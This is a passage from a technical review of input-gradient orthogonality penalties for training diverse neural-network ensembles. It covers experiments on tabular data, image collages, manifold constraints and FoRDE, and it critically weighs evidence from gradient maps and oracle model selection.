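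They also checked whether traces of the random starting weights could explain the poor maps. After training, the gradients were at least ten times as large as before and uncorrelated with their initial values, so such traces probably explain little of the problem in these networks.

### Judging a gradient penalty by gradient maps

Gradient maps are especially weak evidence when the training penalised aligned gradients. If the maps of two such models highlight different regions, this mostly confirms that the penalty reduced alignment. Two models could both use the average brightness of the sky, one averaging the odd pixels and the other the even pixels, and their maps would have no pixels in common. Checking new images would not help, because the maps would not overlap on those either.

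Grad-CAM is not an independent check either. For photographs, Teney and colleagues multiplied each gradient by the corresponding activations before comparing models, a step taken from Grad-CAM. Their 2022 paper then used Grad-CAM maps to argue that models that gave the same answers relied on different parts of an image.

Other attribution methods may share the problem. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that, for smooth enough models, any method satisfying three common axioms gives the gradient times the input plus a remainder, which is zero for linear models. On BlockMNIST, Shah and colleagues found that five other methods also highlighted the uninformative block. One of them was occlusion, which covers patches of the image instead of using gradients.

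Clearer gradient maps are not evidence of better features. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) found that penalising gradient length makes a network less sensitive to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones, and its gradient maps then look more like meaningful parts of the image. Since the dot-product penalty can also shorten gradients, it might improve the maps of two models that still use the same feature. The paper also proves that an ideal classifier's gradients highlight only the informative parts of an image, but that result doesn't distinguish a bird from the sky when both predict the label.

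Teney and colleagues suggest that experts could choose a model by inspecting attribution maps. But Shah and colleagues cite a study by Adebayo and colleagues in which people failed to identify defective models from attribution maps and relied mainly on the models' predictions.

Maps are more convincing when an intervention confirms them. Teney and colleagues used the ordered version of the collages, in which each tile has a fixed position, so feature leakage between positions should not arise. The randomisation test can also check whether the highlighted tile affects the model's decisions. With photographs, one could replace a region that only one model's map highlights and see whether only that model's output changes, though a crude replacement may affect both models by making the image look unnatural.

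Interventions can also target features inside a network. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often name some of these features. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attribution scores for 116 such features with the effects of steering (changing a feature's activation directly). For a linear classifier, the scores had a correlation of only 0.26 with the size of the effects and essentially none with their direction.

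These results concern attribution within a single system, but they suggest comparing two models by steering features rather than by attribution scores. If both models shared a frozen extractor, a researcher could steer one feature and observe both outputs. Like the collages test, this would test only features that someone had already identified.

### Better accuracy without different features

Many experiments on diverse training report the OOD accuracy of the best model in a collection. This is called oracle selection, because it assumes a perfect rule for choosing that model. The best of N models improves when their scores spread out, even if the typical model does not improve. For N draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

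E[best] = μ + c_N σ,

where c_N is about 1.4 for 8 draws and 2.3 for 64. If 64 models have a mean accuracy of 62% and a standard deviation of 1 point, we should expect the best to reach about 64%. If a penalty widens the standard deviation to 3 points, the expected best rises to 69%. Even if the penalty also lowers the mean to 60%, the expected best is still 67%.

Teney and colleagues defend oracle selection on the grounds that the gain is real if the models truly differ and someone can tell which is best. But some of the gain may be luck. With 1,000 test images and a true accuracy of 65%, sampling error has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of 64 equally good models with independent errors would therefore appear about 3.5 points better than it is. The overestimate would be smaller if the models shared errors.

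One safeguard against a lucky result is to choose the model on one dataset and test it on another. Teney and colleagues chose a model on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and tested it on VLCS, a separate collection of photographs. The model also did better on VLCS than its counterpart trained without the penalty, so luck on the first test set is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

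Unpenalised collections should also get the same number of attempts and the same selection rule as penalised ones. On the collages, the best of 32 models guessing independently would score about 51% on a test set of 10,240 images, so selection alone cannot explain scores far above that.

Shorter gradients are another possible cause of better accuracy, particularly under the dot-product penalty. To test this, researchers can train an equally large collection of models with a penalty on gradient length alone, tune it as carefully and select the best model in the same way. On BAR, the best of 64 models had 64.9% accuracy without a penalty, 67.1% with the dot-product penalty and 67.0% with a penalty on squared gradient length. Penalising length alone therefore gave nearly all of the improvement in the best model. On VLCS, the same length penalty did not improve accuracy. On the collages, the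 length penalties that Teney and colleagues tried in 2021 left even the best models at about chance on every tile except MNIST.

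## What do networks learn when the penalty is applied to raw inputs?

On tables of measurements, the orthogonality penalty often produces networks that make different mistakes and together predict unusual cases more accurately. On images, it mostly produces networks that rely on different pixels of the same object.

### Tables of measurements

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on five public two-class datasets, using networks with one hidden layer of 256 units. They compared it with ordinary retraining from different random weights and with four other ensemble methods. They used validation data to choose the penalty strength and the ensemble size, which ranged from 2 to 13 networks.

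They split each dataset in two ways. In the random split, the training and test cases came from the same distribution. In the extrapolation split, they trained on the half of the cases closest to the average and used the more extreme half for validation and testing. This let them tune every method's settings on shifted data, which may not be possible in real applications.

The table gives AUC scores. An AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

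| Data | AUC, retraining | AUC, penalty | Error correlation, retraining | Error correlation, penalty | Squared cosine, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere, extrapolation | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Mushroom, extrapolation | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Intensive care, 1,000 cases | 0.684 | 0.711 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Ionosphere, random | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| SPECTF, extrapolation | 0.83 | 0.84 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
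| Electricity, extrapolation | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Sonar, extrapolation | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mushroom, random | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Electricity, random | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Intensive care, all cases | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The largest gain was on the ionosphere radar data, where the best other method scored 0.90 on the extrapolation split. These scores are for whole ensembles, so oracle selection of a single model can't explain the gains.

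In the intensive-care study, the networks predicted deaths in hospital from laboratory results, vital signs and basic demographics. The penalty made no difference to the AUC on the full dataset of about 1.05 million patient visits, but it helped when Ross and colleagues trained on only 1,000 cases. They suggest that small or restricted datasets leave more room for different predictions on new cases, and that ordinary networks tend to resolve the ambiguity in the same way.

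The benefit does not require semantically different features. Suppose the predictions of M networks have errors with the same variance v, and any two errors correlate at ρ. The error of their average prediction then has variance

v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M).

In the 1,000-case test, validation most often selected eight retrained networks or thirteen penalised ones. With the error correlations in the table, the formula gives 0.83v for the retrained networks and 0.17v for the penalised ones. The formula assumes that all the networks are equally good, but the individual networks gradually got worse as the penalty increased. Errors that differ will partly cancel even if no one can identify why they differ.

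Ross and colleagues also averaged the input gradients of the penalised networks trained on 1,000 cases. The average resembled the gradients of a network trained on all the data, so the individual networks may have been partial or noisy versions of one good model rather than real alternatives to it. The number of networks is also not a measure of how many features the data contain, since two networks with a strong penalty improved predictions about as much as thirteen with a weak one.

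The best evidence for meaningful differences comes from discussions with two intensive-care clinicians. In ordinary networks, higher creatinine slightly lowered the predicted risk of death, which confused the clinicians because high creatinine indicates kidney failure. In one pair of penalised networks, one network associated higher creatinine with higher risk, and the two split most of the other important variables between them. This revealed the overlap between creatinine and blood urea nitrogen. A network that already uses urea nitrogen relies less on creatinine and can give it a misleading sign.

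The clinicians found the penalised networks easier to understand, but this evidence is informal. The penalty can also flip the sign of one gradient entry just because that makes two gradients orthogonal, so the argument that the features differ semantically depends on the new sign being medically plausible.

### Where the gradients separated but the errors did not

The results in the last three rows of the table are less favourable. On the random mushroom split, the gradients were orthogonal but the errors still had a correlation of 0.9, possibly because of the redundant columns described earlier. On the random electricity split, the squared cosine fell from 1.0 to 0.3, but the error correlation fell only from 1.0 to 0.9.

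The full intensive-care dataset shows the same pattern. Validation consistently selected the weakest penalty Ross and colleagues tried, λ = 0.0001. Even this penalty lowered the squared cosine from 0.9 to 0.3, but the error correlation only fell from 0.9 to 0.8. Deaths that no model could predict would make any two networks' errors more alike, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the networks trained on 1,000 cases had the same prediction task and an error correlation of only 0.1.

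### Collages: the favourable result

In 2021, Teney and colleagues trained networks directly on the pixels of their four-tile collages. They first shrank each collage from 64 by 64 pixels to 16 by 16, leaving 64 pixels per tile. The networks had two hidden layers of 16 units.

Without a penalty, all 32 networks relied on the handwritten digit alone. The best accuracy on each of the four test sets averaged 62.7%, close to the 62.5% expected from networks that recognised the digit perfectly and guessed on the other tiles.

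With the dot-product penalty, the average rose to 76.9%. The best of the 32 networks scored 95.6% on the digit, 81.8% on the house number, 69.2% on the clothing and 61.1% on the CIFAR-10 tile. All five runs produced networks that used each of the four tiles. The networks also specialised. The one that did best on house numbers scored 79.3% there but only about 51% on the digit and CIFAR-10 tiles.

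This result comes from a randomisation test, so it is good evidence that penalising aligned gradients on raw inputs can lead to semantically different features. But the dot-product penalty also rewards opposed gradients, so the result is not evidence that orthogonality was responsible.

### Collages: the 2022 rerun

Teney and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022 with different images, a smaller classifier and a different main penalty.

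| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking the images | Nearest neighbour, which keeps original pixel values | Bilinear, which blends neighbouring pixels |
| Contrast | Unadjusted | Local contrast normalisation |
| Nearly black pixels | Unchanged | Replaced with random values up to 0.05 |
| Hidden layers | Two, with 16 units each | One, with 8 units |
| Training steps | About 13,000 | 10,000 |
| Main penalty | Dot product | Squared cosine |

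The paper blends pixels to make the images smoother and a better fit for the assumption of a natural data manifold, which matters for a constraint it introduces. Blending reduces contrast, mostly in the SVHN and CIFAR-10 tiles, so the paper adds normalisation to compensate. It also adds noise to the large black areas around MNIST digits because they are unlike natural photographs.

The noise also means that changing one of these pixels is no longer strictly off-manifold. But random values between 0 and 0.05 have a standard deviation of only 0.014, so gradients there still have little effect on the output.

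The table gives the best accuracy in each collection on two of the tiles and the average over all four. None of these networks had the manifold constraint.

| Version | Training | Networks | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | No penalty | 32 | 50.0% | 50.1% | 62.7% |
| 2021 | Dot product | 8 | 82.1% | 55.8% | 73.7% |
| 2021 | Dot product | 32 | 81.8% | 61.1% | 76.9% |
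| 2022 | No penalty | 8 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| 2022 | Squared cosine | 8 | 50.4% | 50.2% | 63.0% |
| 2022 | Dot product | 8 | 53.5% | 50.5% | 64.2% |
| 2022 | Squared cosine | 1,024 | 58.1% | 63.0% | 71.9% |
| 2022 | Dot product | 128 | 84.9% | 61.5% | 79.2% |

Eight networks with the orthogonality penalty did barely better than eight without it. Randomly blanking input pixels during training (64.1%) and penalising gradient length (63.8%) both did slightly better than the orthogonality penalty.

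Replacing the dot product with the squared cosine accounts for only 1.2 points of the fall from 76.9% to 63.0%. Going from 32 networks to 8 accounts for 3.2 points in the 2021 results. The new images and classifier account for another 9.5 when comparing eight networks with the dot-product penalty in both years. These differences are approximate because results vary between runs, and Teney and colleagues did not test each image change separately.

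The new images still contained the relevant information. A network trained on images where only the SVHN house-number tile predicted the label reached 92.4% on that tile in 2022, compared with 89.7% in 2021. The changes apparently made the penalised networks less likely to use the house number, even though it was no harder to learn on its own.

Larger collections did better, and luck cannot explain the improvement, because the best of 1,024 networks guessing independently would score about 51.6% on a test set of 10,240 images. Some networks with the orthogonality penalty therefore used other tiles, but the best score on house numbers was 34 points below the ceiling.

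### One network, one pixel

When Teney and colleagues plotted the input gradients in 2022, they found that each network trained with the orthogonality penalty relied on only one or a few pixels. They described these trivial solutions as "akin to adversarial examples" because the networks respond to isolated pixel changes that do not occur in natural images.

A single central pixel can often distinguish a handwritten 1 from a 0, because a 1 usually has ink in the middle, where a 0 has a hole. A neighbouring pixel may work almost as well. If two networks each use a different one of these pixels, their input gradients are orthogonal even though both networks are detecting the hole in the 0.

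The digit tile contains 64 pixels, so up to 64 networks can have mutually orthogonal gradients without using any other tile. This fits the finding that, with the penalty, no network used other tiles until there were far more than 32 networks. The whole image has 256 pixels, so 1,024 gradients cannot all be orthogonal, but they can come close, with an average squared cosine over all pairs as low as 0.003.

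A network that relies on one pixel needs a longer gradient than one that spreads its weight over a region. If n pixels carry the same signal, spreading the weight evenly gives the same output with a gradient 1/√n as long, or a quarter as long for 16 pixels. The squared-cosine penalty does not favor the shorter gradient, but the dot-product penalty can when gradients overlap. This may help explain why 128 networks trained with the dot-product penalty did better than 1,024 trained with the squared cosine, but Teney and colleagues did not test this explanation.

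The gradient maps in the 2021 paper showed networks relying mainly on different regions. But for those maps, the researchers shrank the collages by a factor of 16 instead of 4, which would leave 4 by 4 pixels, each covering a quarter of a tile. The maps therefore cannot show whether a network uses a region or a single pixel.

An earlier version of the method had a similar problem. Teney and colleagues first trained the networks one after another, penalising each new network for resembling earlier ones. Each new network used another pixel of the same digit rather than a different part of the image, even after they had trained a very large number of networks. This happened whether they compared the new network with only the previous one or with all earlier ones. They also report that researchers who had tried a sequential method in earlier work told them privately that it usually fails.

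If the earlier networks are fixed, a new one can avoid their gradients with only a small change, and the digit is still the easiest tile to learn. Teney and colleagues found that training all the networks together worked much better, because every pair could move apart at once. But parallel training doesn't solve the problem by itself, since the 2022 networks were also trained together and those with the orthogonality penalty still relied on isolated pixels.

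### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

It might seem that a network relying on odd pixels has learned only noise. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, showed that patterns invisible to people can be truly predictive. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With a label y of −1 or 1, a feature is useful if

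E[y f(x)] > 0.

It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to each input:

E[min over δ of y f(x + δ)] > 0.

A useful feature that fails this second condition is non-robust. Ordinary classification training rewards any feature that predicts the label, whether or not it is robust.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are enough for classification. They assigned each CIFAR-10 photograph a new class, altered the photograph almost invisibly until a trained network put it in that class, and used the new class as its label. The resulting training set looks mislabelled to a person, yet a new network trained on it classified unaltered test photographs well. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the classes of real photographs.

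Some adversarial examples lack such patterns. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish examples that use predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit peculiarities of one trained network. They confirmed that a network learns something about real photographs from training on ordinary adversarial examples, but not from training on examples that don't transfer to other networks.

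They also applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training to both kinds of example. About 95% of the ordinary adversarial examples kept the class the attacker wanted. Of the examples that did not transfer, only 4% kept that class, and 86% reverted to their original class. Crawford and colleagues measure transfer with retrained copies of the network, assuming that retraining leads to the same features. Copies trained with a diversity penalty would be a poor reference, because the penalty is meant to make them learn different features.

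The single-pixel solutions on the collages are closer to predictive features than to bugs, because the best of the eight networks with the orthogonality penalty scored 99.7% on new digits. Whether such a feature is robust depends on the attack. Suppose 16 pixels all equal y. If an attacker may set any one pixel to −1 or 1, the usefulness of a single pixel falls from 1 to −1, while that of the average of all 16 pixels falls only to 0.875. If the attacker may instead change every pixel by at most 0.1, both fall to 0.9.

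Under the definition by Ilyas and colleagues, two neighbouring pixels are different features, but this distinction is of little use here. Replacing the digit changes the evidence in both pixels, so if two networks each rely on one of them, neither can help when the digit no longer predicts the label. The difference between the networks would be useful if a camera had a dead pixel, but not if the label had to be predicted from a different tile in a new setting.

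An imperceptible pattern can still be a separate feature if it varies independently of the visible ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes between dataset artefacts, which are independent of robust features, and small patterns that look meaningless but are entangled with those features. A pixel in the hole of a 0 resembles the entangled patterns. A faint mark left by one hospital's scanner would be an artefact, and a network that used the mark would differ from one that used the tissue.

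Such a difference would still be hard for an expert to recognise. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes non-robust features as noise-like and meaningless to humans. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the question of whether we would use these patterns in our own categories if we could see them. If a diversity method relies on experts to choose a model, the features must be predictive and the experts must be able to tell which ones the model uses.

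### Why tables suit the penalty better

People choose a table's columns and usually give each one its own meaning. A gradient entry for creatinine corresponds to a measurement clinicians recognize, whereas few people would regard a single pixel as a feature. Orthogonal gradients are therefore more likely to separate nameable properties in a table than in a photograph.

Table columns tend to duplicate one another less than neighbouring pixels do. Where columns overlap, as with creatinine and urea or the mushroom codes, networks can divide the same evidence between them, as they divide the evidence for a digit between pixels. Tables usually have fewer columns than images have pixels, so gradients have fewer directions in which to separate without affecting predictions. Gradients on tables also start out much more closely aligned, so the penalty has more alignment to remove.

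The contrast may be partly due to the different tests used. Ross and colleagues measured AUC and error correlations, while Teney and colleagues checked which tile each network used. Networks that use the same feature can still have uncorrelated errors. A comparable test on hospital records would be to shuffle every column except creatinine between patients and check whether each network still predicted deaths better than chance. Ross and colleagues do not report such a test, so their results show that predictions varied more, but not how much the networks differed in the medical evidence they used.

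## Does keeping the gradients on the data manifold help?

Keeping the gradients on the data manifold helped a lot on the collages, where eight networks with the orthogonality penalty had barely done better than eight without it. The idea is to count only directions in which natural data vary, so that relying on different isolated pixels doesn't reduce the penalty. Those directions have to be estimated, and in the collage experiment they were estimated from unlabelled images in which the four tiles already varied independently.

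### Projecting both gradients

Ross and colleagues described this repair in the appendix to their 2019 paper. Let J(x) be a matrix whose columns are tangent vectors, meaning directions that point along the data manifold at x. They replace each gradient by its dot products with these vectors and then take the cosine as before:

E[cos²(∇fᵀJ(x), ∇gᵀJ(x))].

In the earlier example, where all data lie on the line x₁ = x₂, the only tangent direction is (1, 1)/√2. The gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a dot product of 0.71 with it, so the squared cosine between their projections is 1 instead of 0. The penalty now treats the two models as identical, which they are on all natural data.

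If the tangent vectors are orthogonal and have length one, this is the cosine between the projected gradients. With other tangent vectors, the result depends on which ones we choose. In the camera example, photographs vary in both pixels, so projection doesn't change the gradients, and the squared cosine between the paint model and the lamp model stays at 0.5. But we could instead use the tangent vectors (1, 0), the effect of repainting the object, and (1, 1), the effect of turning up the lamp. The dot products are then 1 and 0 for the paint model and 0 and 1 for the lamp model, so the penalty is zero.

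The formula therefore separates nameable features if someone supplies the direction in which each feature changes the image. Ross and colleagues suggest estimating the tangent vectors with principal component analysis (PCA) or an autoencoder. These methods find directions in which the data vary, but a direction need not correspond to a single feature.

### Penalising the off-manifold part

In 2022, Teney and colleagues tried projecting the gradients before comparing them, but this failed in their early experiments with multilayer networks. They attribute the failure to the difficulty of optimising under such a strict constraint. (It did work for linear classifiers on pretrained features.) Their alternative leaves the orthogonality penalty unchanged and adds an on-manifold loss for each model:

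‖proj(x, ∇f(x)) − ∇f(x)‖².

Here, proj(x, v) is the projection of a vector v onto the estimated manifold at x. With an exact projection, the loss is the squared length of the gradient's off-manifold part. This softer version shrinks that part, which the strict version ignores.

How well the soft version works depends on the weights of the two losses. Suppose two models share the on-manifold gradient (½, ½) and have opposite off-manifold parts of length ν. Their cosine is

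(½ − ν²)/(½ + ν²),

and each has an on-manifold loss of ν². With the averaging that Teney and colleagues use, the best value of ν is zero only if the on-manifold loss has at least four times the weight of the orthogonality penalty. With equal weights, the models can lower their squared cosine from 1 to about 0.22 without changing a single prediction on natural data. The required ratio is smaller when the shared gradient is longer, because cancelling it takes longer off-manifold parts. In practice, the collage results were stable over a range of weights.

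### Estimating the manifold

For the PCA version, Teney and colleagues kept the 24 directions of greatest variance, out of 256, which account for about 85% of the total. If the columns of U are these directions, the projection of v is UUᵀv. This is quick to compute, but it uses the same directions at every image, so it treats the manifold as flat. It also treats the remaining 15% of the variance as off-manifold, although real images vary in those directions too.

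An autoencoder can represent a curved manifold. It is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs the image from that code. The variational autoencoder (VAE) in these experiments used codes of 24 numbers. (In a VAE, training also adds noise to the codes and keeps them close to a standard distribution, but the researchers gave this second goal a low weight so that reconstruction would be accurate.)

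The autoencoder takes an image as input, so to project a gradient v, the researchers pass it through the network together with the image x and apply a different operation to each.

| Layer | Operation on the image x | Operation on the gradient v |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Wx + b | Wv |
| ReLU | Set negative entries to zero | Set the same entries to zero |
| Sigmoid | σ(x) | Multiply by σ(x)(1 − σ(x)) |

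In each row, x and v are the values that enter the layer. The right-hand column follows from the chain rule. The final vector is therefore the rate at which the reconstruction changes as the input moves along v. If the autoencoder moved every nearby point to the closest point on the manifold, that vector would be the orthogonal projection of v.

An autoencoder can reconstruct the data accurately without acting as an orthogonal projection. For data on the line x₁ = x₂, it could output (x₁, x₁), which reconstructs every natural input perfectly. This maps (1, 0) to (1, 1) and (0, 1) to zero, whereas orthogonal projection maps both to (½, ½). For a gradient of (0, 1), the strict version would have to compute a cosine with a zero vector. The on-manifold loss still works because it is zero exactly when a gradient points along the line. This may be one reason why Teney and colleagues found the soft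 version resilient to imperfect models of the manifold.

### Collages with eight networks

The table gives the best accuracy among the eight networks on three of the tiles and the average over all four.

| Training | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality penalty only | 99.7% | 50.4% | 50.2% | 63.0% |
| With on-manifold loss, PCA | 97.3% | 69.8% | 60.0% | 72.3% |
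| With on-manifold loss, VAE | 96.5% | 85.1% | 62.1% | 76.2% |
| VAE, after fine-tuning | 99.7% | 90.9% | 67.4% | 84.8% |
| Ceiling | 99.9% | 92.4% | 68.6% | 85.5% |

Before fine-tuning, eight networks with the VAE constraint did better than 1,024 with the orthogonality penalty alone (71.9%), though not as well as 128 with the dot-product penalty (79.2%). The best network for each tile generally did well only on that tile. Four networks were enough to find all four tiles.

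The gradient maps also changed, from isolated pixels to smooth regions. The on-manifold loss favours smooth maps because it pushes each gradient towards a pattern in which the images vary, and image variation is mostly smooth. Teney and colleagues call the change remarkable because their fully connected networks had no built-in preference for neighbouring pixels, but the loss can produce smooth maps without one. The evidence about features comes from the accuracy scores, because the maps show only that the loss took effect.

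Fine-tuning raised the average by 8.6 points with both gradient losses switched off. Each network instead trained on its own masked copy of the images. Each copy kept only the pixels where its network had the largest gradient and filled the rest with values from other images. Training new networks on the masked images gave very similar results. At this stage, the masks keep the networks different from one another. Masking suits collages, but it could not separate features that share pixels, such as paint and lighting.

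Results were excellent with 4 to 24 networks and got worse with more. Teney and colleagues had estimated the dimension of the data manifold at 23.8 from the distances between neighbouring images. They take the match as support for their theory that there can be no more independent models than the manifold has dimensions.

The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers also used the estimate to choose 24 principal components and a 24-number code for the VAE. Either choice limits the projected gradients to 24 dimensions at each image, whatever the true dimension of the data. A better test would change the code length and check whether the breakdown moved with it. The researchers report that the overall results were robust to changes in the VAE, but they don't report whether the breakdown moved.

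The upper limit also differs from the number of features a person would name. If 24 networks each use one of four tiles, at least six of them must use the same tile. Teney and colleagues found that larger collections of networks learned more fine-grained features.

### Mixtures that satisfy every loss

Even with a perfect estimate of the manifold, orthogonal gradients can mix the tiles. Let z₁ to z₄ be 1 or −1 depending on the class each tile shows, and suppose each changes the image along its own direction, of length one and orthogonal to the others. Consider these four models:

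f₁ = (−z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄)/2

f₂ = (z₁ − z₂ + z₃ + z₄)/2

f₃ = (z₁ + z₂ − z₃ + z₄)/2

f₄ = (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ − z₄)/2.

In training, all four tiles match the label y, so every model outputs y. The models' gradients are mutually orthogonal, have length one and lie on the manifold, because the tiles vary independently in the unlabelled images. The same is true of the four models that use one tile each. The two sets have the same classification loss, orthogonality penalty and on-manifold loss, so the training objective does not favour the separate features.

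The randomisation test distinguishes them. With ties broken at random, each mixed model scores about 69% on three of the test sets and 31% on the fourth. The trained networks reached 96.5% on the digits and 85.1% on the house numbers, so they did not learn this solution for those tiles. The tiles differ greatly in difficulty, which may have helped separate them. The clothing and CIFAR-10 scores, both about 62% or lower before fine-tuning, are too low to rule out mixtures on their own.

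### What the unlabelled images reveal

Teney and colleagues estimated the manifold from the training and test images together, without labels. The test images contain every combination of tile contents, such as a handwritten 0 beside a truck, so they show that the tiles can vary independently, which the training images alone do not. This fits the researchers' advice to use unlabelled data of the kind expected at test time, but it makes the problem easier than it would be with only the training set.

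The line example shows what could go wrong without such images. Let x₁ now be a bird's shape and x₂ the background, and suppose both always equal the label. If the unlabelled photographs share this correlation, they also lie on the line x₁ = x₂. A model that uses only the shape has the gradient (1, 0), and one that uses only the background has the gradient (0, 1). Half of each gradient's squared length is off-manifold, so the on-manifold loss favours the gradient (½, ½), which mixes shape and background.

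The same mathematics described two redundant pixels earlier, and there the constraint correctly treated them as one feature. The constraint can't distinguish that case from two separate features that always occur together. Only data in which one feature occurs without the other would show the difference.

Real features also vary within a class, which makes the outcome less clear-cut. Suppose x₁ = y + e₁ and x₂ = y + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are independent noise with standard deviation s. The direction (1, −1), in which the shape and background differ, accounts for a share

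s²/(2 + 2s²)

of the total variance. This is 4% for s = 0.3, so a PCA that keeps just enough directions to reach 85% would discard it. For s = 1, the share is 25% and the PCA would keep it. Pictures in the collages do vary within each class, so training images alone might have been enough to keep the tiles separate. Teney and colleagues do not report a run that would settle this.

### Weighting directions instead of removing them

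The method of Trinh and colleagues, called FoRDE (first-order repulsive deep ensemble), avoids a sharp division between on-manifold and off-manifold directions. Let s and s′ be two networks' input gradients, scaled to length one and expressed in the principal directions of the training images. If λ_d is the variance of the images along direction d, FoRDE measures the similarity of the gradients as

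exp(−(1/2h) Σ_d λ_d (s_d − s′_d)²).

Training pushes the networks to reduce this similarity. A difference in a direction where the data has almost no variance adds almost nothing to the distance. In the line example, the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) differ only perpendicular to the line, so their weighted distance is zero. The scale h adapts during training to the typical distance between the networks.

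Trinh and colleagues trained ensembles of ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested them on clean and corrupted images. The corrupted images covered 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur and changes in contrast, each at five strengths. The table shows the ensembles' accuracy, with the orthogonality penalty of Ross and colleagues for comparison.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
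|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 96.3% | 78.1% | 81.8% | 54.3% |
| Orthogonality penalty | 96.4% | 78.2% | 81.9% | 54.4% |
| FoRDE, all directions weighted equally | 96.3% | 78.0% | 82.1% | 54.1% |
| FoRDE, weighted by variance | 96.1% | 80.5% | 81.4% | 56.1% |

On corrupted images, pushing raw gradients apart made almost no difference, whether through the orthogonality penalty or through FoRDE with equal weights. Weighting the directions by variance improved results by about two points, but made results on clean images slightly worse. An intermediate weighting kept part of the improvement without hurting results on clean images.

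The gain could have a cause other than different features. Trinh and colleagues explain that their weighting also makes every network rely more on high-variance directions, which is already known to help against corruption. To compare the two effects, they gave an ordinary ensemble a first-layer prior that favours such directions. It reached 78.7% on corrupted CIFAR-10, so the prior alone gave only about a quarter of FoRDE's improvement. They argue that complementary features account for the rest, but they did not test which features each network used.

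FoRDE takes the variances from the training set, so it needs no additional images, but it also inherits the training set's correlations. If shape and background nearly always occur together, the direction that separates them has little variance and gets little weight.

### Diffusion models as a map of the manifold

Teney and colleagues expected that newer generative models could provide better projections than a VAE. One candidate is the diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images and can generate new images from pure noise. As *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) points out, diffusion models have no short code like a VAE's, so their tangent directions must come from somewhere else.

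*Landing with the Score* (2025) derives them from the denoising step. Let s(x, σ) be the score, the gradient of the log-density of the data after adding noise of size σ. The denoised image is then

v(x) = x + σ²s(x, σ).

For data on a smooth manifold, the paper proves that as σ shrinks, v(x) approaches the point on the manifold closest to x, and the matrix of derivatives of v approaches the projection onto the tangent directions. With an exact score, this matrix is symmetric, so it avoids the non-orthogonal projection of the autoencoder that outputs (x₁, x₁), but a trained network only approximates the score.

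Two other methods start from how the model generates data. *GeoEdit* (2026) slightly perturbs the noise that produces an image and applies PCA to the resulting images, which gives local tangent directions without computing derivatives. *Diffeomorphic Optimization* (2026) keeps the directions that the generator stretches most and discards those it compresses. These methods are intended for tasks such as image editing and optimisation, not for comparing classifiers. Any of them could in principle supply the projection in an orthogonality penalty, though finding it for every training image would take more computation.

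A more accurate map would not solve the problem of correlated data and might make it worse. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models on images in which several features, such as the colour, shape and size of a drawn object, always occurred together. At intermediate stages of training, the models generated combinations that were missing from the data. With further training, they fitted the data almost exactly and rarely generated such combinations.

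Scimeca and colleagues used the generated images to train 100 networks to disagree in their outputs, without comparing gradients. All the networks relied on colour before this training, and at most 11% relied mainly on another feature afterwards. With real images of the missing combinations, the figure was only slightly higher, at 16%, so the disagreement losses may limit the effect more than the generated images do. The experiment does not show whether a partly trained diffusion model would have separate tangent directions for colour and shape.

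Whether a diffusion model generates new combinations of features depends on its biases. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* that, among the diffusion models consistent with the training data, the one that generalises as people expect is typically the simplest. If so, a manifold learned from images in which two features are correlated would separate them only if the generator's simplicity bias favoured treating them as independent.

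## Does applying the penalty to learned features help?

Applying the penalty to learned features helps a little on its own and much more together with the manifold constraint. The clearest evidence comes from the collages, where Teney and colleagues compared gradients on a pretrained network's activations instead of on pixels. The average best accuracy rose from 62.6% without a penalty to about 66% with one, and to above 80% when the manifold constraint was added. On photographs and tissue images, some penalised models did better on OOD data, but accuracy alone doesn't show which features they used.

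In this version, a pretrained extractor turns an image x into activations h(x), and several small classifiers take those activations as input. The penalty compares the classifiers' gradients with respect to h. Because the classifiers share the extractor, each activation means the same thing for all of them. This avoids having to compare the internal activations of separately trained networks.

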